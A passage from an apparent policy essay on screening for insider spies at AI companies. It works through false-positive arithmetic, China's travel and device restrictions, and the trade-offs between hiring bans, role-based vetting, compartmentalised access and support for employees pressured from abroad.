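If a company with 5,000 employees uses a test that catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 50 innocent people, whether the company has five spies or one. If there is only one, the chance that any flagged person is the spy is 0.9 ÷ 50.9, or about 2 per cent.

Real tests are much worse. In 2003 the US National Research Council did a similar calculation for lie detectors, assuming 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people.

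Citizenship would be an even worse test. If 38 per cent of the 5,000 came from China and the company excluded them all, it would lose 1,900 people to remove at most one spy. The exclusion would miss a spy like Schena or Abouammo, neither of whom came from China.

A weak test can still be useful if a flag leads only to a closer look. If the 51 flagged people go through a second, equally good check, it will flag an average of 0.8 spies and 0.5 innocent people, so someone who fails both is a spy about 60 per cent of the time. This works only if the checks look at different things. If both flag people for family visits to China, the same innocent people will fail twice.

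Testing fewer people also helps. If only 200 employees can reach the weights, the first test wrongly flags two of them, few enough for an investigator to look into properly and discreetly.

### China's own restrictions

China also worries about losing AI secrets through its people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would give away confidential information. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

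The Chinese government is also wary of foreign devices. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that it had ordered officials at central government agencies not to use iPhones or other foreign phones for work or bring them to the office. The foreign ministry replied that China had issued no law or regulation against buying or using such phones, but that does not rule out an internal instruction.

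Travel limits make elicitation and recruitment harder, but they cut researchers off from conferences and colleagues. Holding employees' passports would also make some of the best people want to leave. An American company could copy the useful part without restricting travel, by asking staff with the most sensitive access to report trips and offering them clean devices to take with them.

### Middle courses

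| Measure | Known cases it might have affected | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hiring Chinese citizens | Ding | Abouammo, Schena, Alfozan and the Iranian engineers | Loss of many top researchers, some of them to China |
| Vetting by role, repeated every few years | Ding, who had an undeclared second job | People recruited between checks, and careful spies | Delay and intrusion for a small group |
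| Compartments | Ding and Abouammo, who both had wide access | Insiders who need the secret for their work | Slower research |
| Support for staff under pressure from abroad | None, since coercion played no known part | People who spy for money, ambition or loyalty | Very small |

The EU's code requires vetting by role, which follows directly from the screening arithmetic. The main weakness of this approach is that an American firm can't check much about someone's past in China or Saudi Arabia. The government can find out more, and the June memorandum allows it to help. But companies should keep the final decision, because otherwise officials would gain quiet influence over who works at the most powerful AI companies. Vetting has to be repeated, because even a good check can't predict the future. Everyone in a sensitive role should be asked the same questions about debts, outside jobs and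 foreign ties.

Limiting each employee's access to sensitive information does more than restricting hiring, because it reduces the harm from an undetected spy and treats all nationalities alike. Google gave many employees access to many of the documents that Ding took, which is hard to justify whoever one thinks is likely to spy.

Support for staff is the least tested option and the cheapest to try. A company could give employees a confidential contact and a lawyer, and promise that they won't be fired for reporting a threat to their family. It could also move them off sensitive work for a while on the same pay. Immigration law discourages reporting, because people on the common H-1B work visa usually have no more than 60 days to find another employer if they lose their job. A visa holder who gets a threatening call from home therefore has a strong reason to keep quiet. The government could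 protect the immigration status of people who come forward, which might bring in more information about Chinese recruitment than a hiring ban would.

The case for a hiring ban would be stronger if investigators showed that China regularly and successfully forces AI researchers in the United States to hand over secrets. Even then, it would make sense to start with people who have close family in China and access to the most valuable secrets, and to offer them a different project before refusing them a job.
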